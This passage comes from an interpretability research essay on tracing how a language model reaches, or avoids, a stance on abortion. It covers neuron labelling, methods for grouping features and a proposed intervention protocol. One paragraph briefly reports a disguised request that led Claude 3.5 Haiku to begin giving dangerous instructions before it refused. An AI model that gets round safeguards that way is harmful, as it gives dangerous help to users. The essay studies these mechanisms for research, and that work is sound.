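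These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but the diagram is weaker evidence because it leaves out more than 90 percent of the circuit and the researchers chose the rest for its readable labels. Some of those labels are still odd. The automatic description of one "Dallas" neuron is mostly about Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

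Two studies from November 2026 strengthen the case for neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also looked at which earlier units drive each neuron and which later units it affects. Most neurons had a single "mode", or kind of job, or had one mode that mattered far more than the rest.

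In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron may fire on many unrelated inputs, but in the cases they sampled, it contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. In *Part 2*, they found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

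Cammarata (2026), now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence for superposition and can study networks directly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Nearly 90 percent of these sides had one main function, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the earlier figure of 1.7 percent and the new figure of 90 percent aren't directly comparable. For GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70 percent have one main meaning.

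Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the example neurons still appear to have more than one. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but can't be sure they understand all of it, since it could play a different role in combination with others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, but that evidence is less relevant here because AlexNet is an early image classifier.

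Neurons now seem a reasonable choice for tracing a single answer, especially in a model without good transcoders. Nanda's objection still matters for contested topics. A neuron that responds mainly to abortion might count as clean in an audit even if a minor part of its behavior, such as responding to one side's vocabulary, is what affects the verdict.

### How a unit gets its label

Most work on the neurons of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct uses labels from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 of them, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Their method has three steps:

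1. They run the model on a large collection of chats and web pages and save the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. A language model called the explainer reads 10 to 20 of these passages, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a description. It does this 25 times with different selections.
3. Another model, the simulator, sees only a description and some new passages. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

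A description's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a useless description. The highest-scoring description becomes the label. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently just detects a piece of spelling, although the vague description sounds more like a concept.

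On 100 random neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. With a different simulator, which Choi and colleagues hadn't trained for the task, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. So it's fairly safe to say that the automatic labels are at least as good as the expert's, but the scores themselves depend a lot on the simulator. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

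One weakness of the labels for tracing is that they describe only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a high attribution on a given prompt sometimes have activations outside the range found in those passages. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 percent. But an activation in the top 3 percent can easily come from text unlike anything the explainer saw, because a label is based on only the few most extreme passages in a corpus of billions of tokens.

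Second, like the feature labels described earlier, they leave out what the unit does to the output. Shone and Dunlap give an example from layer 28 of the same Llama model. One neuron has a simple effect on the output, adding the name "John" to the stream on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common as inputs, and Transluce's description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

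*NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to refine explanations of what activates a neuron. The models break a broad explanation into parts, sort the parts into separate meanings, and revise each one by checking it against the neuron's activations. This should help with neurons that respond to several things, but a better account of when the "John" unit fires would still not show that it makes the model more likely to output "John".

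### Supernodes made by hand

In the original method, a researcher reads the passages that activate each important feature and the tokens it promotes, then groups features that seem to play the same role in the prompt. That role may involve only part of what a feature responds to. For example, a feature that responds to both Texas and something unrelated can join the "Texas" supernode, because only its response to Texas matters in a sentence about Dallas.

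Doing this by hand takes a researcher one to two hours for a full graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, and Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of two hours per prompt. It also leaves a lot out. For example, the hand-made version of the Dallas graph featured on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes, and its replacement score, counting only influence through these features, is 0.30.

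The researcher's expectations are a bigger problem for contested questions. A graph about abortion has no known step like "Texas" to look for, so the researcher might well group its features into "pro-life" and "pro-choice" because people divide the debate that way. An automatic method at least applies the same rules to every graph, although those rules also contain assumptions.

### Grouping by probe prompts

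Birardi and Paulo sort features by how they behave on several related prompts. A language model writes four or five variations of the original sentence, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" or "A state in the United States is Texas". The program runs all of them and records where each feature is most active.

One feature in the Dallas graph, for example, was most active on "is" at the end of the sentence, so it could have been a feature for the word "is". On variations of the sentence, it was most active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore label it "Say (capital)".

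Fixed rules assign each feature to one of four roles:

| Role | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Detects one word | strongest on the same token in at least 80 percent of the prompts |
| Promotes a word ("Say X") | strongest on function words such as "is" or "the", and not in the first few layers |
| Relationship | active across much of the prompt instead of at one point |
| Detects a concept | strongest on several related content words |

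Features with the same role and the same name then form a supernode. On the Dallas graph, this grouped 458 features into eight supernodes and gave a replacement score of 0.53, up from 0.30 for the hand-made version. A user can check every assignment by looking up which threshold the feature crossed. But Birardi and Paulo chose the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and didn't measure how much the groups would change with different ones.

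One test of the groups was whether suppressing one state's supernodes and amplifying another's would make the model replace the first state's capital with the second's. This worked for 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 percent for random features from the same layers and 4.2 percent for features chosen only for their high influence. Swaps of book authors succeeded 77.8 percent of the time, swaps of company founders 41.7 percent and swaps of painters 18.9 percent. Automatic and human grouping could be compared on swaps to Texas's capital, where the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the human groups for 38.

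In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, without moving the model towards any particular new answer. So a researcher who disables some features and sees a model stop writing "legal" has learned very little about those features. The result is much more informative if the model switches to an answer predicted from the labels.

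### Grouping by a language model

Patel and colleagues tried the simplest approach, giving the feature descriptions to a language model and asking it to form the groups. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to group features in graphs from Gemma-2 2B. GPT-5 mini first receives the 50 most influential features and proposes named supernodes. It then assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges duplicates, drops irrelevant groups and moves misplaced features. Grouping costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

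The researchers ran the pipeline on 100 sentences about capitals, half with a state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It found a supernode for the right state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing the supernodes lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling their activations raised it, so these groups of features affect the answer.

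Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic groups with ones made by people on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81 percent of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67 percent for the human groups and 22 percent for random ones. When it had to pick the passages that activate a group's members, it succeeded about 82 percent of the time for both automatic and human groups.

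I would not read the first result as proof that the machine groups better, because the test rewards groups whose members have similar descriptions.

 A person may have put two features together for what they do in the graph, even though their descriptions differ.

The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges of the graph, so it groups features without using the causal links between them. It does receive the tokens that each feature promotes, and its instructions keep features that promote a word separate from those that represent or suppress it. It also receives the prompt and the model's likely answers, which helps it find relevant groups but could lead it to find the steps that a reader would expect. To prevent this, the instructions require group names to come from the descriptions alone.

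Because the method takes few resources, researchers can use it to look for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another model rate them, and read the ten highest-rated graphs themselves. One was for a sentence about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continued with "Animated". The graph had separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other categories, all active at once. A graph of a contested question might similarly show several candidate answers at once.

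### Grouping by what units do

*ADAG* ("Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs"; Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by their causes and effects, and considers their descriptions only after forming the groups. The method works with any kind of unit, but the paper applies it to the neurons of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

For every neuron in a graph, the program first computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

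input attribution from token i = token i's vector · gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that vector

output contribution to logit j = the neuron's activation × gradient of logit j with respect to that activation

The first list shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate answer. Both include effects that pass through other tokens and layers. Such effects are common. In a test on random neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

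The program then compares every pair of neurons. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. If a is the similarity of two neurons' input lists and c that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean:

s = 2ac / (a + c)

The harmonic mean, s, is high only if both a and c are high. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words (a = 0.9) but have quite different effects (c = 0.1). An ordinary average would give 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives 0.18. If their effects are opposite, c is zero and so is s. The program averages s over all the prompts in which both neurons appear.

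The result is a table S of similarities, which spectral clustering turns into groups. It treats the neurons as points in a network and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. If D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total link strength, the program computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every neuron k coordinates, and neurons with strong links to one another end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the points into k groups. The user has to choose k.

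Arora and colleagues compared variants of this procedure on the capitals questions. With 64 groups, they obtained the following:

| Method | Unevenness of group sizes | Cohesion (−1 to 1) | Opposing pairs in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ordinary average of a and c, negatives set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| ADAG without dividing by link strength | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
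| k-means on the two lists joined together | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| spectral clustering on the joined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The harmonic mean makes only a small difference. Most of the improvement comes from comparing inputs and outputs separately and from dividing by link strength. Without that division, a few groups become very large. Even ADAG's cohesion score is low, which suggests that many neurons don't fit clearly into one group. A pair of neurons counts as opposing only if the two have opposite effects on every candidate token. Two neurons with the same effect on three irrelevant tokens but opposite effects on " legal" and " illegal" would not count.

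The program writes labels only after the groups are formed, one for each group's inputs and one for its outputs. For the input labels, it reuses Transluce's explainer and simulator, with attributions in place of activations. For the output labels, it shows Claude Haiku 4.5 how much the group raises or lowers each candidate token, and the model writes a description. The same model then predicts those effects from the description alone. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and real values.

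The researchers compared these labels with human ones on eight supernodes they had already made by hand for the Dallas question. For inputs, an expert's labels scored 0.779 on average and the machine's scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the machine's 0.812. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because it kept the best of 20 attempts. The expert also did clearly better on the inputs of the "say Austin" group, scoring 0.665 against 0.437. Still, the machine had a large lead on outputs, which ordinary labels don't describe.

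The complete pipeline found the expected steps without human help. Llama normally answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 percent. When the researchers switched off the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7 percent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Switching off a group labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4 percent. Most of the 64 groups had little effect when switched off alone, so a group with a convincing label isn't necessarily important.

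### Groups of similar descriptions

Transluce's Monitor, a tool for inspecting Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, instead groups neurons whose descriptions have similar meanings. For each neuron that is active or influential on a prompt, a language model condenses the neuron's description to a short phrase. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Monitor then clusters the embeddings at a distance threshold of 0.6, and a language model writes a title for each cluster. A lower threshold would give more and narrower clusters.

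OpenAI had done something similar for GPT-2. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* quotes its researchers as saying that they embedded the explanations of neurons, clustered them, and asked GPT-4 to label the clusters. The method is quick and gives a useful overview of the subjects a prompt brings up. Dasdan and colleagues also grouped neurons by the similarity of their descriptions when they asked Llama about abortion.

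Such a cluster contains neurons with similar labels, and labels come from the text that activates a neuron. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the members have similar effects. An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of group can be. Suppose a model has to answer "legal" or "illegal" and three units are active:

| Unit | Description | Input from "abortion" and "legal" | Effect on " legal" | Effect on " illegal" | Effect on the gap |
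|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | arguments about bodily autonomy | 3 and 1 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| B | disputes over bodily autonomy | 3 and 1 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| C | Supreme Court rulings | 2 and 2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

Clustering by description puts A and B together, perhaps under the title "Bodily autonomy", and leaves C by itself. ADAG would instead group A with C and leave B by itself. A and B have identical inputs, but their output similarity is −0.8, so their overall similarity is 0. A and C have an input similarity of 0.89 and an output similarity of 0.95, so their overall similarity is 0.92.

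Units like A and B are quite plausible. Text about bodily autonomy includes both arguments that appeal to it and arguments that reject it, so each unit could help the model continue one kind. If both units respond to the whole subject, their labels will be almost the same.

Switching off a whole cluster can hide the effects of the units in it. Suppose a researcher switches off A and B, both units in the "Bodily autonomy" cluster. The three units together favour " legal" by 2 points, and the gap is still 2 without A and B because their effects cancel. The researcher may conclude that bodily autonomy plays no part in the answer. But switching off A alone would change the gap to −1, so the model would favour " illegal", and switching off B alone would raise the gap to 5.

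Functional groups avoid this mistake, but they depend on which outputs the researcher traces. If the model's reply begins with "Abortion is a complex issue", a graph of the first token will contain effects on " Abortion" and its competitors. A and B might affect those tokens in the same way, and ADAG would then put them in one group too.

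## How would one trace the path to a stance, or to a refusal to take one?

Most of the tokens in a long reply about abortion are words like "the" and "many" that have little to do with the position it takes. A researcher therefore has to choose a token, or a pair of tokens, to represent the stance before building a graph. If the choice is poor, even an accurate graph won't explain the stance.

### Choosing a token to explain

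Multiple choice is the easiest format to trace. The prompt labels one option A and the other B, and the model answers with a letter. But models can prefer a letter whatever it stands for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 3 when A means legal and by 1 when A means illegal. The model chooses A both times. If the two preferences simply add up, then

preference for legal = (3 − 1) / 2 = 1

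preference for the letter A = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

A graph of either prompt alone would mostly explain the preference for A.

A letter also has no meaning of its own, so the model has to use attention to copy it from the option it favours. Standard attribution graphs don't explain why the model attended to that option.

Comparing "Legal" with "Illegal" in a one-word answer avoids some of these problems. But the graph still covers only part of Pew's question, because "legal in all cases" and "legal in most cases" start with the same word. Those two answers differ only at "all" or "most", so tracing the choice between them requires a separate graph.

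To trace a stance in a free reply, someone first has to find the token that commits the model to a side. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study of why models make mistakes. They had four language models each pick the earliest token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the result. On three sets of tasks, at least two models chose the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87 to 89 percent.

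Tan and colleagues then looked for a replacement token that would lead the model to a correct answer. The same check would work for a stance. If a reply contains "should be legal", the researcher can change "legal" to "illegal" and let the model continue. If the new text argues for a ban, the word commits the model to a side. If it continues "illegal only in rare cases", the model commits later in the reply.

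Hedging is harder to tie to one word, because a hedged reply can open with "Abortion is", "There are" or "People disagree". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest starting the graph from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing. One could find a direction for hedging by averaging the activations over many hedged replies and subtracting the average over direct ones. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library accepts directions as targets. One could also trace several selected tokens and combine them into one graph for a sentence, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes.

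However, a direction that separates two kinds of answer doesn't necessarily cause the difference. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes a feature in a Qwen model that was active on 89 percent of the answers that resisted a contradictory cultural norm and on 37 percent of those that didn't. Intervening on single features changed the wording of at least 83 percent of the answers, but intervening on this feature changed whether the model resisted in only about 3 percent of answers.

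### What a contrast cancels

Tan and colleagues trace the difference between two logits instead of the value of either. If h is the final vector at the position and u is the stored vector for a token, then

gap = logit of "Legal" − logit of "Illegal" = h · (u_Legal − u_Illegal)

Whatever raises both logits equally cancels out, which removes much of the computation that both answers need, such as recognising that the user has asked a question and wants one word. But the subtraction can also remove the thing the researcher is looking for. In the following invented example, the model can begin its reply with "Legal", "Illegal" or "Abortion" (as in "Abortion is a complex issue"):

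| Unit | "Legal" | "Illegal" | "Abortion" | "Legal" minus "Illegal" | "Abortion" minus "Legal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request for a verdict | +4 | +4 | +1 | 0 | −3 |
| bodily autonomy | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| fetal life | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| contested topic | −1 | −1 | +5 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 6 | +1 | +1 |

The model's most likely reply is a hedge, because "Abortion" has the highest total. The main reason is the unit for contested topics, which has no effect on the gap between "Legal" and "Illegal". A researcher who traced only that gap would explain an answer the model didn't give. The gap between "Abortion" and "Legal" reveals the hedging, but the unit for fetal life has no effect on it. The researcher therefore needs one contrast to explain which side the model favours and another to explain why it declined to choose.

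Contrasts have a mixed record on realistic tasks. Tan and colleagues applied them to errors that small Qwen3 models made in instruction following, mathematics, programming and agentic tasks. In one case, a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden commas. The researchers contrasted the comma with the alternative " and". The word "commas" in the instruction had no effect against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in a 4-billion-parameter model.

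The contributions of the input words were enough to explain most errors outside mathematics. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even after the researchers built a graph. Each node in their graphs was a whole residual-stream vector at one layer and position, so a graph could show where a preference built up but not which concept produced it. To check the method, they masked the most important input tokens in 60 cases. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to change the model's first choice.

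However, the researchers could study only 17 to 41 percent of the errors in this way, often because they found no single replacement token that corrected the answer. The method could exclude just as large a share of replies about abortion. It would probably exclude careful replies more often than blunt ones, since blunt replies are more likely to depend on a single word.

### Whether the decision comes earlier

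Even a well-chosen token may come after the model has settled on an answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B with simple arithmetic. For example, they asked whether the sum of four numbers was even and told the model to end a five-line reply with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, they computed

δ = log P("yes") − log P("no")

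where each probability covers a set of phrasings that the researchers specified for that answer. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (odds of about 7.4 to 1) and the favoured answer no longer changed. On the questions about even sums, this happened 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict on average. When the model had to compare two sums, it happened 31 tokens before, after only a handful of tokens. Some of these early commitments were to wrong answers, so δ predicts what the model will write and not what is true.

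For a reply about abortion, a researcher could compute δ for "should be legal" and "should be illegal" after every sentence. If δ settles in the first sentence, a graph of the verdict two hundred tokens later may mostly show the model staying consistent with its own text. But δ settling early doesn't show that anything early caused the verdict. Zhang and colleagues shifted δ by changing activations, but this did not reliably change the answers the model went on to write.

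For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen define planning by cause and effect. A model plans a word or concept if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word or concept at some point after the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write the kind of text that leads up to the word or concept.

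In the simplest example, Qwen3-14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The attribution graph contained features for "accountant" that pushed the model towards "an". Across a set of similar sentences, suppressing such features made a correct "an" less likely. Where the model had got the word wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features didn't.

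The evidence from rhyming couplets was weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and raised those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the altered words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original ones. With the intervention still on, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from either.

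Other studies did find backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often activates features for a rhyming word before it starts the line, and that altering those features changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering affected both kinds of planning across 23 open models. So nobody can assume that a model does or doesn't plan the end of a reply about abortion.

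A similar experiment could settle the question for a particular reply. Suppose some features at the end of the prompt seem to favour legality. The researcher suppresses them, lets the model write a new reply, and cuts both replies off just before the verdict. The researcher then runs the old text with the features suppressed and the new text with them restored. If the verdict depends on the features even when the text is the same, they have a lasting effect of their own. If it depends only on the text, the stance took shape in the earlier sentences, and the researcher should trace those.

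### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request

The closest published work to tracing a hedge on abortion identifies circuits that lead a model to withhold other answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model would advertise either product alone but refused to advertise the mixture, which gives off a toxic gas. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the word "I".

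In the graph, features for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. These activated a group for harmful requests, then one for refusing, and finally one that promotes "I" at the start of a refusal. Another group, for warning the user, was also present, but the features for refusal and for the assistant's role held it down. The researchers then suppressed parts of this circuit in Haiku itself:

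| Suppressed group | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| harmful request | something closer to a public service announcement |
| conversation between a human and an assistant | an immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

These interventions are useful because they could have contradicted the graph. If the groups had been mislabelled, or if suppressing them had merely disrupted the model, we would have no reason to expect three coherent replies, each consistent with the loss of the suppressed group. The third result is the most convincing because it confirms that the circuit for refusing was preventing a warning, which few people would have guessed.

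Haiku has a different circuit for questions it can't answer. When it was asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the probability that it would start with an apology was 99.7 percent. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default in any conversation with a user. When a question is about a familiar person such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess. But strengthening the features for unknown names didn't make it refuse the question about Jordan, so the graph seems to capture only part of the mechanism.

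A graph of "I" would be less useful for abortion, because the word could begin either an apology or a stance such as "I think abortion should be legal". The researcher would have to check how the reply continues, or trace a later token.

Some refusals begin in the middle of an answer. In one test, a disguised request led Haiku to start giving dangerous instructions, but it began the next sentence with "However" and refused to continue. In the attribution graph, features for harmful requests and for the start of a new sentence together promoted that word. Many hedged replies also use "However" to change direction, so the starts of sentences seem a sensible place to look for such changes.

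The follow-up experiment showed that the important step happened in the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed and so does not explain. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features and kept attention fixed, Haiku refused directly. When they kept the features off but let attention change, it continued to comply.

### How a stated intent to do harm changes a multiple-choice answer

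A later experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) looked directly at attention. It used 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

That figure is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. If Haiku had reliably identified the right answer and then given the other one, its accuracy would have been near zero. The researchers tested three explanations.

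The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct. Haiku has a feature that normally marks correct answers. This feature was weaker in the harmful context, but it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases, so the information about which answer was correct was mostly still there.

The second possibility was that the model selects the correct option as usual and a later layer reverses the choice. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. In the harmful context, these heads often attended more to the wrong option, so the problem arose before a later layer could reverse the choice.

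The evidence supported the third explanation, that features for refusal interfere with these heads. An attention head compares a vector at the current position, called the query, with a vector at each earlier position, called the key. The better they match, the more information the head takes from that position. On the query side, the researchers found a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is typically active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers worked equally well.

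The feature lowers attention to positions where features for harmful content are active, and it barely interacts with the feature for correct answers. In one of the heads, its interaction with the harmful-content features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The correct option apparently loses attention because it looks harmful in this context, and the model often chooses the wrong option instead.

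One test result fit this account less well. If the model rejects the correct option because it looks harmful, suppressing the harm feature on that option should fix the answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81 percent. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may assess harm in many layers at once, so that suppressing one feature isn't enough. They also ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

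When a model is forced to choose between lettered options on abortion, its answer could reflect which option looks more objectionable to put forward rather than which one it would otherwise favour. A standard attribution graph would not show the difference.

### Whether hedging works the same way

There are some reasons to expect a similar mechanism behind hedging on abortion. The researchers found that the "refuse and redirect" feature is involved not only in dangerous requests but also interacts with a feature for users who list medical symptoms, whom the model usually declines to diagnose and sends to a doctor. Giving a survey of opinions on abortion instead of a verdict is similar. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even in the harmful context, so the behaviour comes from later training or depends on it, as does much of the hedging on abortion.

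The model might also hedge because its default "can't answer" circuit stays on. Known answers switch that circuit off, but a question with no agreed answer may not activate anything strong enough to do so. This would be much the same reason that the model can't name Batkin's sport. This is speculation, but it is easy to test, because the same "can't answer" features should then be active on both questions.

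Models hedge and refuse at very different rates. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how often five current models refused when asked for one side of a political question, and how often they volunteered opposing views. GPT-5.5 refused 1 percent of the time and added opposing views 37 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 3 and 42 percent. If one mechanism produced both behaviors, something else would have to explain why it leads to caveats so much more often than refusals.

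*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. For a matched pair of prompts, adding the direction for missing knowledge made the model's explanation of its refusal refer more to lack of knowledge, and adding the one for safety made it refer more to safety. Declining to take a political side could well have its own direction.

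A model may also hedge because it has no leaning to hide. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests otherwise for the model it studied, in which alignment training left "partisan structure intact". To tell a suppressed leaning from a missing one, the researcher also has to look at the gap between the two sides. The next section covers what happens when researchers change such partisan structure.

### A protocol for the abortion question

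All the numbers in this protocol are invented. The model could be an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3, compared with a base version.

The researcher begins with about twenty wordings of the same question. Half call for a one-word answer, as in "Should abortion be legal or illegal?", and half leave the reply open. The wordings also vary the order of the options and use synonyms such as "allowed" and "banned". Two comparison questions have the same form, one about theft, on which nearly everyone agrees, and one about the death penalty, which is contested. The researcher sets aside half of the wordings for testing.

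The next step is to measure the model's behaviour. Suppose that in the one-word versions, the logit for "Legal" is on average 2.0 higher than the logit for "Illegal", and it remains higher when the options are swapped. In the open versions, the model starts with "Abortion is a complex issue", and the logit for "Abortion" is 3.0 higher than the logit for "Legal". These two results need separate explanations, each with its own contrast. Tan and colleagues excluded pairs with a gap of 1 or less, partly because small numerical errors can shift a logit by about half a point, and the same rule would be sensible here.

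The researcher then builds a graph for each contrast, checks for strong opposing features before pruning, and notes how much of the influence comes from error nodes. If most of it comes from them, the graph is too incomplete to interpret. Otherwise, the researcher groups the features by their causes and effects and names the groups. Before intervening, the researcher writes down what should happen when each group is suppressed or raised, which prevents adjusting the labels later to fit the results.

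The first section described three routes to the same sentence: a stock phrase, opposing considerations, and a learned habit of moderation. Together with the possibility of an early decision, they give four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | The gap depends on the exact wording, and groups that respond to familiar phrases produce most of it. | The gap is stable across synonyms, and suppressing the phrase groups changes it no more than suppressing random features does. |
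| Opposing considerations | Suppressing "bodily autonomy" lowers the gap, and suppressing "fetal life" raises it. | Either group has no more effect than random features, or both move the gap in the same direction. |
| Learned moderation | Suppressing "contested topic" makes the open replies take a side, on the death penalty as well as on abortion. | The replies remain coherent and still hedge, or the base model hedges just as much in the same format. |
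| Early decision | Changing a group at the end of the prompt changes a later verdict even when the text in between stays the same. | The verdict depends only on the text in between. |

Both hypotheses can be true. A model might weigh opposing considerations when it has to answer in one word, and otherwise give a moderate answer out of habit.

The interventions on the one-word versions might produce these results on the wordings set aside:

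| Suppressed features | Gap on abortion | Gap on theft |
|---|---|---|
| none | +2.0 | −6.0 |
| "bodily autonomy" | −0.5 | −5.9 |
| "fetal life" | +3.5 | −6.1 |
| 20 random sets, range | +1.2 to +2.4 | −6.3 to −5.6 |

The random sets match each group in size and layers, as in Birardi and Paulo's experiments. Their second control, features chosen only for high influence, would also be useful here.

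These results would support the hypothesis of opposing considerations. Suppressing either group moves the gap in the predicted direction, and by more than suppressing any random set does. It also leaves the answer on theft almost unchanged, so the intervention hasn't just damaged the model's ability to judge what should be legal. If suppressing "bodily autonomy" had lowered the gap only to 1.7, which is within the random range, the hypothesis would have failed even if the label seemed convincing.

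A failure like this counts against the hypothesis only if the intervention can work at all. The transcoder may have missed some of the relevant features, or the researcher may have intervened too weakly. To check, the researcher can apply the same intervention to a question where the group ought to matter, such as one about what the principle of bodily autonomy means. If the answer doesn't change there either, the test was too weak to refute the hypothesis.

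The open replies need a stricter standard, since almost any strong intervention will change their wording. People who don't know which intervention was used should sort the replies into those that favour legality, those that favour a ban and those that take no side. Suppose that suppressing the "contested topic" group reduces the share that takes no side from 95 to 30 percent, while suppressing random sets of features never brings it below 90. This would be good evidence that the group contributes to the hedging. If the model then favoured legality under some wordings of the question and a ban under others with the same meaning, there would be little reason to think that the hedging hid a settled view.

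## Does changing internal features change a model's stance?

Several research groups have changed a model's political or moral answers by changing its internals, though none started from an attribution graph of features. Most used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model writes. Their results leave little doubt that changing a model's internals can change its stance, but they are weaker evidence about why a model takes the stance it does without intervention.

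### Turning a balanced answer into advocacy

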